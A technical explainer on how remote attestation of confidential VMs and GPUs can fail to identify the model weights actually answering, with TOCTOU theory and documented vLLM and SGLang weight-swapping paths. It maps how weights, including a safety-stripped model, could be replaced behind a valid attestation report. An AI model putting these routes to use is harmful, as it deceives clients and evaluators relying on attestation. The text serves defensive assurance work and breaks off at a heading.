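# Gaps between what attestation measured and the AI model actually serving

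## What an attestation report says about a served model, and when it was true

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party which software it started with. The proof is a signed statement called an attestation report. The signing key is rooted in the processor, so the people who run the machine cannot forge a report without extracting that key. Companies that serve large language models use attestation to reassure customers who send them private text. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) names Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing as one such service and mentions similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. WhatsApp summarizes messages through another, which Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes in detail, and the model developer Cohere sells a third.

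A language model is mostly a file of weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model answers. The server usually reads this file some time after the machine has started, but the attestation report describes the machine at startup and may contain nothing about the file. A client can therefore hold a valid report and still not know which model is answering. To find out, the client needs to know what was hashed, when, and whether it could have changed since.

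### The confidential virtual machine and its launch measurement

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others under a control program called the hypervisor. On an ordinary cloud server, whoever controls the hypervisor can read and alter the memory of every VM on it. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) prevents this. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with keys that, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hypervisor and host operating system never possess. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX and Arm's is CCA.

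This protection applies only to attacks from outside the VM. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual threat model treats the VM's own software, and whoever controls its configuration, as trusted. Memory encryption does not stop an administrator with a login inside the VM, or a flawed program running there, from replacing a model after startup.

The client's knowledge of the VM begins with the launch measurement, a hash of its initial contents. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data; finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.) AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) sets out how it comes about. The hypervisor sends three kinds of command to security firmware on a separate processor inside the chip:

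1. SNP_LAUNCH_START opens a new hash computation.
2. SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE inserts data into the VM's memory and adds that data to the hash.
3. SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH closes the hash and stores the result, 384 bits long, as the VM's measurement.

The hypervisor can start the VM only after that. Once the VM is running, the firmware no longer accepts SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE, so the measurement can't include anything that happens later.

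According to Galanou and colleagues, this hash usually covers only the virtual firmware, the first small program a VM runs. A variant called measured direct boot extends the coverage to the operating system kernel, the initial RAM disk (a temporary file system the kernel uses while starting) and the kernel's command line. It places their hashes inside the firmware, which checks them during boot. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that Intel TDX machines instead record the firmware in the launch measurement and the rest of the boot chain in runtime measurement registers, to which software can keep adding hashes after launch.

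Verification of everything else has to start from this small measured core, as it does in the WhatsApp service. Its launch measurement covers the firmware, kernel, command line and initial RAM disk. The RAM disk contains a SHA-256 hash of the main file system and checks the file system against it before continuing. The main file system contains a package loader and an attestation agent, which check the containers, prompts and models that arrive later. The hardware attests only to the launch measurement. Software performs every later check, and the client relies on those checks because the launch measurement identifies the software at the start of the chain.

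### What the report contains and how a client checks it

Software inside the VM can request reports at any time. In AMD's format, a report includes the launch measurement, the policy under which the VM runs (such as whether the host may debug it), the versions of the chip's security components, an identifier for the VM, and 512 bits that the VM's software can set to any value. The format has no field reserved for identifying a model. The firmware does not interpret the 512 bits, and according to AMD, its signature proves only that they came from the VM described in the report. If software in the VM writes a model's hash there, the client still needs a reason to trust that software.

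The verifier, usually the client's own software, first follows a chain of certificates from the key that signed the report up to the chip maker's root key. It then compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects. *RFC 9334*, the remote attestation architecture published by the internet standards body IETF, allows the measurement to be matched against one value or a set of acceptable ones.

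How much a verifier learns from the comparison depends heavily on where the reference value comes from. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, distinguishes two cases. If the software is open source and the build is reproducible, or if the vendor publishes the finished program, anyone can compute the hash and inspect the software it identifies. If the software is secret, the vendor supplies the hash, and the verifier learns only that something with that hash is running. Most commercial model weights fall into the second case. Meta, for example, submits the digests of its models to a log that an outside company maintains, but it classes the models as private and does not release them to researchers.

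A dishonest host could record a good report and present it again months later. To prevent this, the client sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and checks that the report's signature covers it. A host could also fetch a fresh, genuine report from a well-behaved VM while directing the client's traffic to a different machine. To guard against this, the VM generates an encryption key pair, keeps the private key in its protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the report. A client that encrypts a message with that public key knows that only the VM in the report can read it.

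The WhatsApp design combines the two. For each client request, the attestation agent generates a new key pair for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. It bundles the client's nonce, the chip's certificates and the proofs for any files loaded later, then requests a report from the chip whose free field carries digests of the public key and the bundle. The agent sends all this inside the TLS certificate. The client checks that the nonce is its own and that the key digest in the report matches the key the connection uses. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a similar arrangement with a different encryption protocol. On AMD machines, the customer's proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the key, while on Intel machines it accepts a token from Intel's attestation service that stays valid for a few minutes.

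All of this assumes that the signing key has stayed in the chip. Imamura cites TEE.fail, a 2026 attack in which researchers extracted attestation keys by tapping the memory bus with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can write any measurement into a report.

### A fresh signature on an old measurement

According to the IETF document, a nonce shows only that the report was signed after the verifier generated the nonce. It does not show when the signed values were generated. They may be much older than the signature, and the document gives values generated at boot as an example. If a confidential VM launches on Monday and a client sends it a nonce on Friday, the client receives a report signed on Friday that contains Monday's hash.

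A renewed report shows that the VM is still running and still holds the key, and it would include anything that software has since added to a runtime register. For whatever the platform measured only at startup, the renewed report repeats the original value with a new signature. Cohere is therefore only partly right when it tells customers that a successful check describes the machine as it is now, and not only as it was when the service went live, because fresh evidence keeps replacing the old.

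The IETF document offers a way to catch stale values. The attesting machine reports how old the value was when it signed, the verifier adds the time since it sent the nonce, and it rejects the evidence if the sum exceeds a limit. This works only if the verifier trusts the machine to report the age correctly. AMD's report has no field for the time of launch, so software in the VM would have to supply that figure too. Meta instead bounds the age by restarting all its confidential VMs regularly and having its approvals of VM images expire after a few weeks. Even a value measured a moment ago can be out of date, since the machine may change state immediately after producing the evidence. The IETF document treats this race as unavoidable and aims only to narrow the interval to one that the client will accept.

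### The path of the weights from storage to the GPU

The weights are first stored on a disk or in network storage, outside the VM's protection. They therefore need encryption and integrity checks, as Shiina and colleagues note of disk data in general. An inference server, the program that holds the weights and answers requests, reads them into the VM's private memory. Once they are there, the host cannot read or alter them.

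Data in the VM still has to reach the graphics processor (GPU), which cannot read the VM's private memory directly. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the route on NVIDIA's H100 by instrumenting the open parts of the driver and intercepting calls to the closed ones. When the VM starts using the GPU, the driver and the GPU establish a shared secret and derive a set of keys from it. Software in the VM encrypts the data with one of these keys and places it in a staging buffer, a stretch of unprotected memory that the host can also see. An engine on the GPU fetches the data, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into a region of GPU memory that the host cannot access. Inference servers normally use CUDA, an NVIDIA software layer whose central libraries are closed source, and the researchers could not determine how secure the CUDA path is.

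A large model may run on several GPUs, which exchange data over a link called NVLink. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation encrypts that link, but the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, does not. Meta lists the unencrypted link as a remaining weakness of its service.

The launch measurement covers none of these steps. At most, it covers the program that carries them out, and only if the chain of checks starting from the firmware extends to that program. Encryption stops the host from substituting other weights in transit, but it protects whatever file the inference server sends, even if it is the wrong one.

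NVIDIA's confidential GPUs also sign attestation reports, but these don't close the gap because they cover the GPU's firmware, driver and settings. Gu and colleagues describe a report as 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration setting, plus data identifying the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware. The verifier downloads the matching reference values from NVIDIA and compares them record by record. Cloud documentation describes the same scope. Google Cloud lists verification of the driver and the VBIOS, and Cohere adds that debugging is off and confidential mode is on.

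This procedure does not measure model weights, and it is hard to see how it could. The reference values come from NVIDIA, which issues them for its own drivers and firmware and has no list of its customers' models. In the sequence that Gu and colleagues describe, the VM also verifies the GPU before allowing it to accept work, so the weights have not yet arrived when the check happens. A second GPU report after the weights load would list the same components.

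### One timeline, four questions

These events fall into an order that recurs in every case of a model changing behind a valid report.

| Event | What happens | What the standard CPU and GPU reports reveal about it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The hypervisor fills the VM's initial memory and the chip fixes the launch measurement | The hash of the initial contents |
| Load | The inference server reads the weights and copies them to the GPU | Nothing, unless measured software hashed the weights and put the hash into the evidence |
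| Check | The client sends a nonce, receives a report and compares it with reference values | A VM with this launch measurement is running and holds the key to the connection |
| Change | Someone replaces or alters the weights in use | Nothing |
| Answer | The model processes the client's prompt | Nothing about the weights; the key ties the connection to the VM |

Security engineers call the interval between checking something and using it a TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use") gap. Here, the gap appears to run from the client's check of the report to the model's answer, and a client can shorten it by requesting a new report before every prompt. This does little to verify the weights, because each new report contains the value measured at launch. For the weights, the gap therefore runs from launch to the answer, and the check misses changes made during that time, even those made just before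 the check.

"Which model is this?" therefore turns out to be four questions, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence on the next.

**Which code started?** The launch measurement answers this, as far down the boot chain as the checks extend.

To learn which weight file the server read, the client depends on measured software that hashes the file and reports the result. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the base model's weights together with an adapter that modifies the model, once at startup, and signs the digest. The WhatsApp service loads a model only after checking a proof that its digest is in the outside log. This check is less specific, because any logged model of the right category passes until it expires, which takes months, or until Meta revokes it.

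A digest computed at load time identifies the weights now in memory only if nothing has written to them since. Neither the CPU's attestation report nor the GPU's contains a hash of the model currently in GPU memory. The client has to infer whether the weights are unchanged from how the inference server behaves, in particular whether its code, which the client may be able to inspect, offers any way to alter weights after loading.

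*Trusted Model Environment* goes further than most designs here by signing a statement for each inference that ties together the model, the input, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the output. However, every statement identifies the model by the same digest, which the system computes from the weights at startup. The paper concludes that a matching digest ties every later statement to exactly this model. This follows only if the weights have not changed since the system hashed them. If they changed after startup, later statements would still carry the original digest and their signatures would still verify.

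The answer may also come from a machine that the client never checked. In the WhatsApp service, the client verifies an orchestrator, a confidential VM that receives the request and passes work to other confidential VMs where the models run. The orchestrator verifies those VMs using the same kind of report. The client therefore verifies the model only indirectly, and depends on the orchestrator's code applying the right policy.

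### Why the identity of the weights matters for safety

A safety evaluation applies only to the set of weights that was tested. If testers establish that a model resists prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the text it reads), that result does not carry over to a retrained version, even if both run under the same name on the same attested server.

Imamura proposes a way to attach such findings to a deployed model without publishing its weights. An auditing program runs the tests inside a protected environment and signs a certificate that binds the scores to the digest of the weight file. An open-source inference server in a confidential VM then hashes the weights it loads and includes the digest in its attestation evidence. If the two digests match, the client can apply the scores to the model on the server. Imamura has not yet implemented this design for language models; the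 prototype runs a security scanner over Python scripts.

The certificate records a finished computation, so it needs no nonce of its own and is meant to be reused across many deployments. It remains valid when the model on a server changes, because the tested file's digest and scores stay the same. Those scores apply to the answers a client receives only if the server's digest describes the weights producing them. In this design, the server computes that digest when it loads the weights. If an operator changes the weights in memory an hour later, the client will still match a genuine certificate to a genuine report, but the answers will come from a model that nobody has tested.

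## How the problem was first defined on small devices

Security researchers worked out the theory of this gap on microcontrollers, the small computers inside sensors, meters and industrial equipment. In *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020) gave what they believe is the first formal definition of the problem. They also designed RATA, a small addition to the chip that records when the device's program last changed and includes that record in the attestation result.

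The problem was first defined for chips such as Texas Instruments' MSP430, which run at 1 to 16 MHz and have about 64 KB of addressable memory. They execute their program directly from a region called program memory. Attestation on such a chip is in one respect stricter than on a confidential VM, because the device hashes its program again at every request instead of repeating a value from startup. The verifier sends a fresh challenge. Code in read-only memory then computes a keyed hash over all of program memory, using a key derived from the challenge and a secret that other software cannot read. The verifier has the same secret, so it can compute the hash expected from the correct program and compare the two.

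### Malware that erases itself

A correct result shows only that program memory held the right program while the device computed the hash. Suppose a city's energy meters attest once a day. An attacker could rewrite a meter's program to report false readings, let it run, and restore the original just before the next check, so that every check passes. The attacker doesn't need to know the schedule, because the malware can watch the network connection for an attestation request and erase itself when one arrives.

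The paper defines security against this as a game between the verifier and an attacker. Let P(t) be the content of program memory at time t, and M the content the verifier expects.

1. The verifier picks a start time t₀.
2. The attacker gets full control of the device's software and may run the attestation code at will.
3. At a later time t₁, the attacker receives a challenge c.
4. The attacker wins by returning a response H with Verify(H, c, M) = 1, even though P(t) ≠ M at some time t with t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁.

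A scheme is TOCTOU-secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning: Pr[win] ≤ negl(l), where l is the length of the key. To check the last two hours, a verifier sets t₀ to two hours before t₁. An attacker can easily win against ordinary attestation by changing the program, changing it back and then running the genuine attestation code. The definition covers only the time before t₁, so a device that passes can still change a moment later.

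### Why measuring more often does not close the gap

Some earlier systems had devices measure themselves on a regular or unpredictable schedule and report the results later. This narrows the gap, but malware can still infect a device and remove itself between two measurements. To catch all malware, the time between measurements would have to be shorter than the fastest malware needs to infect the device, run and remove itself.

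De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculate what that would cost. The share of processor time left for the device's real job is

U = C_app / (C_app + C_RA),

where C_app is the number of cycles that the application runs between measurements and C_RA is the number that one measurement takes. Suppose the fastest malware needs a million cycles. C_app must then stay below a million. Measuring just 4 KB of program memory takes 3.6 million cycles, about half a second at 8 MHz, so U is below 1/4.6, or 21.7%. The device would spend almost four fifths of its time checking itself. Even a million cycles may be too generous, because malware that only has to switch an output on to trigger a motor could finish much sooner. Random timing does not help, since the longest possible interval would still have to be shorter than the malware's visit.

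### A record of the last change

RATA leaves the frequency of checks alone and adds a memory of what happened between them. With a trusted clock on the chip, it works as follows:

1. A hardware module watches the signals for memory writes. These may come from the processor or from direct memory access (DMA), which lets other components write to memory without going through the processor.
2. When a write lands in program memory, the module copies the current time into a reserved field, the Latest Modification Time (LMT).
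3. Software can read this field, but any attempt to write to it resets the chip.
4. The field lies within program memory, so the keyed hash covers it. The device sends the time along with the hash.
5. The verifier accepts the response only if the hash matches the expected program and the recorded time is earlier than t₀.

Malware cannot hide by erasing itself, because the erasure is also a write. Reprogramming the chip through a cable requires a restart, and RATA updates the field at every restart. The paper proves that an attacker who could win the game against RATA could also forge responses in VRASED, the attestation system RATA builds on. A model checker, a program that tests a design against logical rules, confirmed that the hardware module behaves as the proof assumes.

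Cheap microcontrollers rarely have a secure clock, so a second variant uses the verifier's challenges as timestamps. If program memory has changed since the last attestation, the hardware copies the next challenge into the field. Otherwise it leaves the old one. The verifier records when it received a valid response to each challenge. If the field still holds Monday's challenge on Friday, the program has not changed since Monday's response. If it holds a newer challenge, the program has changed since then, but the verifier cannot tell exactly when.

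This variant depends on the device accepting challenges only from the real verifier. Otherwise, an attacker could tamper with the program and then replay an earlier challenge to restore the old value. Challenges must also never repeat, which is why the authors reject the simpler idea of storing a single "changed" bit. They say an attacker could defeat it within two requests.

*IDA* (Arkannezhad, Feng and Sehatbakhsh, 2024), a later design, uses a single bit anyway. If the program has not changed since the last successful attestation, the chip authenticates the verifier's nonce directly; otherwise it authenticates a full hash. The design needs less storage than RATA and allows interrupts and DMA during attestation. However, its security argument is informal and does not prove that the design avoids the earlier objection.

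De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon built both variants of RATA on a reprogrammable chip running an open-source version of the MSP430. The percentages below are relative to the unmodified processor and include VRASED's hardware.

| | With a trusted clock | Without a clock |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | When the program last changed | Whether it changed since an earlier good response |
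| What the design requires | A read-only clock synchronized with the verifier | Authenticated challenges that never repeat |
| Extra logic | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Extra registers | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| Extra memory | 128 bits | 512 bits |

RATA adds no processor time to an attestation and usually saves some. Once the verifier has checked the full program, the device can attest to the 32-byte record alone until the program memory changes. This takes about a tenth as long as attesting to 4 KB of program memory, and the saving grows with the size of the memory.

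The record covers only program memory, so an attacker can corrupt a program's data and make its unmodified code run in the wrong order without leaving a trace in the record.

### A key made at boot and used later

The attacker in RATA has to remove the malware before every check, but malware can stay on devices that produce their evidence at boot. Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber (2022) demonstrated this in *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation*, which targets DICE, a standard from the industry body Trusted Computing Group.

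A DICE device boots its firmware in layers. As it boots, it measures the layers and derives an attestation key from the measurements and a secret unique to the device. If the firmware has been altered, the key is different and the verifier rejects it. The top layer, which usually contains the application, keeps the key in memory and uses it to answer later challenges.

The weakness is that the key represents a check made at boot, but anyone who obtains it afterwards can use it. Malware that gets in while the device is running can copy the valid key and keep using it, even after restarts, when the altered firmware produces a wrong key. The researchers tested this on a commercial Bluetooth microcontroller, using a bug they had planted, and the verifier still accepted the device after they altered its firmware. A real attacker would need a similar bug and a copy of the firmware, and they consider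 both realistic.

They compare five countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | How it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware updates | A fix changes the correct key, which exposes devices that cannot produce the new one | Someone has to discover the bug first |
| Secure boot with a forced reset | The device runs only signed firmware, and the verifier can make it restart | Needs extra hardware; a reset may be dangerous, for example in a car |
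| A fresh input to the key at each boot | A key copied earlier stops working | Each new attestation needs a restart, and the device must store a nonce or counter |
| Attesting first, then deleting the key | The key is gone before the device opens any network service | Each new attestation needs a restart, and the device must store a counter |
| Writing firmware in Rust, a memory-safe language | Prevents many of the bugs that let malware in | Developers must rewrite existing code |

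The paper favors the fresh input and the early deletion of the key for most uses. Both prevent an old key from being used to attest new firmware, but the evidence still describes the device at boot. Malware that arrives after one restart and removes itself before the next would pass the checks at both restarts.

A confidential VM resembles a DICE device in this respect, though its signing key is better protected. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD keeps that key in a separate security processor. An intruder inside the VM does not need to steal the key, since the chip will sign the old launch measurement again on request.

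### What carries over to an inference server

RATA's definition fits model weights well. P would be the memory that holds the weights, M the expected weights, and t₀ the time the server finished loading them. Like a microcontroller's program, weights normally stay the same between updates, so any write after t₀ would be a warning sign. RATA doesn't monitor data memory because its devices cannot execute code there, but its hardware module only compares addresses, so it would work equally well for weights.

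A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, and hashing all of it for every client would be slow. With a record of when the weights were last modified, the server could hash them once and then attest to a few bytes. The record covers only past changes, so a client would have to check it after receiving the answer. If the last change came before the client sent its prompt, the weights did not change while the model was answering.

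A service that runs on several machines has a further problem, which *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) describes for networks of small devices. If an attacker compromises machine A after it passes its check, and machine B then passes, the verifier wrongly concludes that both are sound. The paper on RATA shows how last-modified records can help. If every machine passes, all of them were in a valid state from the latest recorded change on any machine until the verifier sent its earliest request. If that interval is empty, the verifier cannot confirm that the whole group was valid at any one moment.

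Larger computers also have virtual memory, which makes changes harder to detect. An address on a microcontroller always refers to the same physical location, but a server uses page tables to translate a program's addresses into physical ones. An attacker who controls those tables can make a program read different data without overwriting the original. *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2008) describes this problem on PCs with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements. After the system had measured a login program, the researchers altered it in memory so that it accepted wrong passwords, and the stored measurement stayed the same.

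Their remedy is similar to RATA's record. The processor's memory hardware would detect changes to measured memory and notify the TPM. They considered rehashing the memory after every change, but for speed they chose to add a random value to the TPM's register at the first change, so that the register would no longer match the reference value. Their prototype used a modified hypervisor instead of new hardware to monitor both physical memory and the page tables, with almost negligible overhead. It did not cover DMA, which would be a serious omission on a server where devices constantly move data in and out of memory.

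No current confidential VM or GPU appears to offer a hardware record of the last change to a region of memory. AMD's nearest equivalent is the Reverse Map Table, which according to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) tracks how memory pages are assigned to VMs, the hypervisor and firmware. The table guards against the hypervisor, and it does not record when software inside a VM overwrites one of the VM's own pages, because the page's owner stays the same.

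Asad and colleagues regard Intel's and Arm's designs as structurally similar to AMD's, so those designs are unlikely to keep a last-modified record, though they might. NVIDIA's GPUs resemble DICE devices. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU derives its attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. The GPU's attestation report does not record writes to GPU memory.

AMD's hardware can, however, prevent some writes. Mao and Chang (2026) explain in *PS-UIE* that a confidential VM can have up to four privilege levels, and that the Reverse Map Table stores separate read, write and execute permissions for each. Software at the highest level can therefore make a page read-only for the operating system below it. They use the highest level to check program files before the operating system may execute them, and to keep a log that a verifier can inspect. Their system would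 not check a weight file, because the server reads weights as data and does not execute them. A similar design could write-protect weights in the server's main memory, but the table does not control the GPU's memory, which holds the copy that produces the answers.

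## Replacing the weights of a running inference server

vLLM and SGLang, two open-source inference servers, have documented functions that replace a model's weights in GPU memory without restarting the server. Their developers built these functions mainly for training. In a confidential VM, however, whoever controls them can change the model without changing the launch measurement.

### Why servers accept new weights while running

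In reinforcement learning, a model attempts practice tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. An inference server often generates the attempts, so its copy of the weights falls out of date whenever the trainer finishes a step. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde et al., 2026) explains that the server needs regular updates so that the attempts come from the latest or a recent version of the model. Otherwise the scores are less useful to the trainer.

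Restarting the server for each weight update would be slow. In LMSYS's blog post *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), starting up a model of about 1 TB on eight GPUs took 8.8 minutes, about 94% of which was spent reading the weights from disk. Some in-place updates are much faster. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that updating a trillion-parameter model takes several minutes from disk, about 50 seconds by broadcast from the trainer, and about 7 seconds by direct transfer from one machine's memory to another's.

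Commercial hosts use the technique too. Fireworks AI swaps a new snapshot of the weights into every replica of a running deployment when the customer signals that the snapshot is ready.

### vLLM's four phases

vLLM's *Weight Transfer* divides an update into four phases:

1. **Initialize.** The trainer and the server's worker processes open a channel. They do this once, before training begins.
2. **Start.** The server prepares to receive weights.
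3. **Update.** The trainer sends the weights, in one call or several.
4. **Finish.** The server does any remaining processing, such as quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory.

The trainer can control all four phases from another machine. According to vLLM's *NCCL Engine*, the server's operator only has to name the transport at startup. The server does not hash the new weights or compare them with an expected value in any of the phases.

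vLLM documents six transports:

| Transport | How the weights reach the server |
|---|---|
| NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs | The trainer broadcasts them from its own GPUs |
| CUDA IPC | Another process on the same GPU shares the memory that holds them |
| Sparse NCCL | The trainer broadcasts only patches to the existing weights |
| Sharded RDT | Each worker pulls the slice it needs from the trainer's GPUs |
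| NCCL M2N | The trainer sends them rearranged, because the two sides split the model differently |
| ModelExpress | The server installs a published version, which may come from remote object storage |

The first five load weights from another process, usually over a network, and ModelExpress can fetch them from remote storage. All six can therefore load new weights without reading the disk that held the original model. A system that checks every read from that disk, such as the Linux feature dm-verity, would not check weights loaded this way.

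The disk may never have held the model. SGLang has an option that makes a new server wait for its initial weights to arrive through an update before it answers requests. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) describes another method, in which a new server copies its weights from one that is already running. For DeepSeek-R1, this saves about 600 GB of local storage. In both cases, hashing the model disk at startup would not identify the weights on the new server.

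The server also transforms incoming weights before using them. According to *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), a worker joins some blocks of weights, rearranges them, cuts out the slice for its own GPU and may quantize the result. It then copies the finished weights into already allocated GPU memory. The bytes in GPU memory therefore differ from those in the model file, and hashing them would not reproduce the file's digest. To check GPU memory directly, a verifier would need a separate reference value for each way of splitting and quantizing the model.

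In that group's largest test, 32 training machines updated 16 inference machines, each with eight H100 GPUs, in 7.53 seconds. An update that fast could happen after a client checks the attestation report and before it sends its next prompt.

### Changing the weights in the middle of an answer

Hao and colleagues describe three ways for vLLM to handle unfinished requests during a weight update. The server can abort them, wait for them to finish, or pause them and resume them afterwards. In the third mode, called "keep", the old weights may generate the beginning of an answer and the new weights the rest. The client does not have to resend the request and may not notice that its answer came from two models.

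Old weights can also influence an answer through the KV cache, where the server stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server can reuse those results. vLLM's *Sleep Mode* cautions that the hashes used to find matching entries do not cover the weights. Unless the operator clears the cache or separates its entries by weight version, the new model may use results computed with the old weights.

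SGLang can report which version of the weights generated each part of an answer and, with an optional setting, which version processed each part of the prompt. A signed statement that names one model per answer, as in the system *Trusted Model Environment* describes, cannot list several versions. SGLang's report also relies on version labels, which have their own problems.

### Sleep mode and updates from disk

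vLLM's sleep mode frees most of the GPU's memory without stopping the server. Level 1 copies the weights to the machine's main memory and restores them when the server wakes. Level 2 discards them. The operator then reloads the model from disk or sends new weights, and vLLM recommends this level for updating a model.

Resuming from level 1 sleep should restore the same model, unless privileged software inside the VM alters the copy in main memory. After a level 2 sleep, a reload from disk uses the current model file, which may have changed since startup. An optional setting keeps chosen weights through the sleep, for parts of the model that training doesn't change, so the server can resume with a mixture of old and new weights.

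vLLM (2025) also promotes sleep mode as a quick way to switch between models and reports that inference is 61–88% faster than after a cold start. In its example, two servers run with sleep mode enabled. If both run in one confidential VM, the launch measurement is the same whichever of them is awake.

SGLang can load new weights from disk without sleeping first. The caller gives the path to another model, and SGLang accepts it if it has the same architecture and parameter size. This condition prevents crashes, but a version of the model with its safety training removed would normally meet it, because fine-tuning usually changes the values of the weights without changing their number or arrangement.

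SGLang can also verify the checksums of model files, but this check is off by default. It doesn't cover weights that arrive directly from a trainer's memory, because there is no file to check.

### A cache that outlives the server

When an inference server restarts, it normally rereads the weights from disk, and measured software can hash them again. SGLang's weight cache daemon, introduced in August 2026, removes this disk read. The daemon is a separate process that loads and prepares the weights once and keeps them in GPU memory. A restarted server connects to the daemon and uses the same memory without copying anything. LMSYS reports that this cut the loading time for a 1 TB model from about 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds.

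The daemon is off by default. An operator can have the server start it or connect the server to one already running. Before using the cached weights, the server compares its configuration with the daemon's. The comparison covers the model's path, architecture and revision, how the model is split across GPUs, the quantization method, the number format, the GPU type, and the software version. If anything differs, the server reads from disk or stops with an error.

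This comparison is meant to catch configuration mistakes, and none of the fields depends on the values of the weights. If someone replaced the model file but kept the same path and revision label, a restarted server would pass the comparison and keep using the old weights. A program that hashed the file during the restart would then report the digest of a model that isn't running.

Several servers can share one daemon's copy of the weights. LMSYS plans to let the daemon refresh weights in place, which would presumably change the model for every server sharing that copy. Regular VM restarts like Meta's would force a new read from disk because they end the daemon, but restarting only the server would not.

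None of these methods changes the launch measurement:

| Method | Source of the weights | Does the launch measurement change? |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM weight transfer | A trainer, another process or remote storage | No |
| vLLM sleep, level 1 | A copy in main memory | No |
| vLLM sleep, level 2 | A file on disk or a new transfer | No |
| SGLang update from disk | Any compatible model the server can read | No |
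| SGLang weight cache daemon | GPU memory filled before the server restarted | No |

The documented procedures for these methods do not add a hash to a runtime measurement register either.

### Version labels and health checks

Both servers can attach a version label to the weights, which helps a trainer track which version produced which attempts. Whoever sends the update chooses the label, and the server doesn't compute it from the weights, so a client can't rely on it to identify the model.

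The label and the weights can therefore change independently. vLLM documents a call, `/update_weight_version`, that changes only the label. The label is also optional in both servers' update calls, so the weights can change without a new label. In one of SGLang's examples, the server reports its version as "default". Running the server in a confidential VM does not help, because measured code will still repeat whatever label it received. A weight digest is better evidence because measured code can calculate it from the weights.

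A health check is weaker still, because it shows only that the server is responding. vLLM warns that an update that fails partway through leaves the model mid-reload, while the health check still returns 200, the HTTP success code. The operator has to resend the whole update before the server generates more text. Until then, the weights may match neither the old model nor the new one, in which case their digest would match no file on disk.

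SGLang offers a stricter check that makes the model generate one token (a word or piece of a word). This would detect a model that cannot run at all, but almost any working model would pass.

### Defaults that restrict updates

Both projects restrict these functions by default. vLLM accepts weight-transfer and sleep calls over HTTP only if the operator sets the environment variable `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1`, and sleep mode needs an additional option. vLLM's *Security* tells operators never to set that variable in production.

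That page, however, lists `/update_weights` among the calls available without development mode, which contradicts the weight-transfer documentation. According to the same page, vLLM's ordinary API key protects only certain groups of calls, and `/update_weights` is not in any of them. A verifier would have to read the code of the exact version that was measured to find out which document is correct.

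vLLM also has a second interface, gRPC, which the operator enables with a different option. It has no authentication, and a program that can reach it can start a weight update if the operator has configured transfers.

SGLang requires an administrator key for its update calls. If the operator has not configured one, the server refuses the calls with HTTP error 403, even if the request includes the ordinary API key. But in SGLang-Omni, a sibling project, SGLang's *RL Admin Control* leaves the administrative calls open unless the operator sets a key.

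These restrictions are aimed mainly at outsiders who can reach the server over a network. A client who relies on attestation may also distrust the operator, who can set the development flag and holds the administrator key. The defaults matter to that client only if the operator cannot change them without changing the attestation evidence.

### Whether the measurement covers the flags

The same server program can accept or reject weight updates, depending on its startup settings. Two confidential VMs might boot from the same image and run a startup script that reads these settings from a source outside the measured files. If only one VM receives the development flag, their launch measurements are still identical, so a client cannot tell which VM permits updates, even after reading all of the server's source code.

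The client therefore needs to know where the settings come from. The kernel's command line, which measured direct boot covers, is separate from the command line that starts the inference server. If the server's command line is in a script on a measured file system, anyone with a copy of that file system can read it. The client also needs to know where the environment variables are set, because vLLM's development flag is an environment variable and SGLang can take its administrator key from one.

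SGLang can read its settings from a configuration file, but command-line options override that file, so measuring the file alone is not enough either.

SGLang can also list its command-line arguments on request. If the client asks over a connection bound to the attested VM, and the measurement covers the server's code, the reply is reasonable evidence of those arguments, but the list might not include an administrator key set through an environment variable.

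SGLang's design lets a client conclude that the server will reject its documented update calls, provided the measured files start the server without an administrator key and nothing outside those files can add one. For vLLM, the client would have to check that the development flag and the gRPC option are both absent, and would still have to resolve the contradiction about `/update_weights`.

Even then, other software in the VM may provide another way to replace the weights. An administrator with a login could restart the server with new settings. By default, vLLM loads every general plugin it finds, and these plugins run inside its worker processes. Deployment software can add its own controls. For example, NVIDIA's Dynamo, which manages groups of inference servers, provides calls for pausing a worker, updating its weights and resuming it. The client has to examine all of this software and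 its settings before it can treat a digest from load time as the digest of the model that is answering.

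## Adding a LoRA adapter while the server runs

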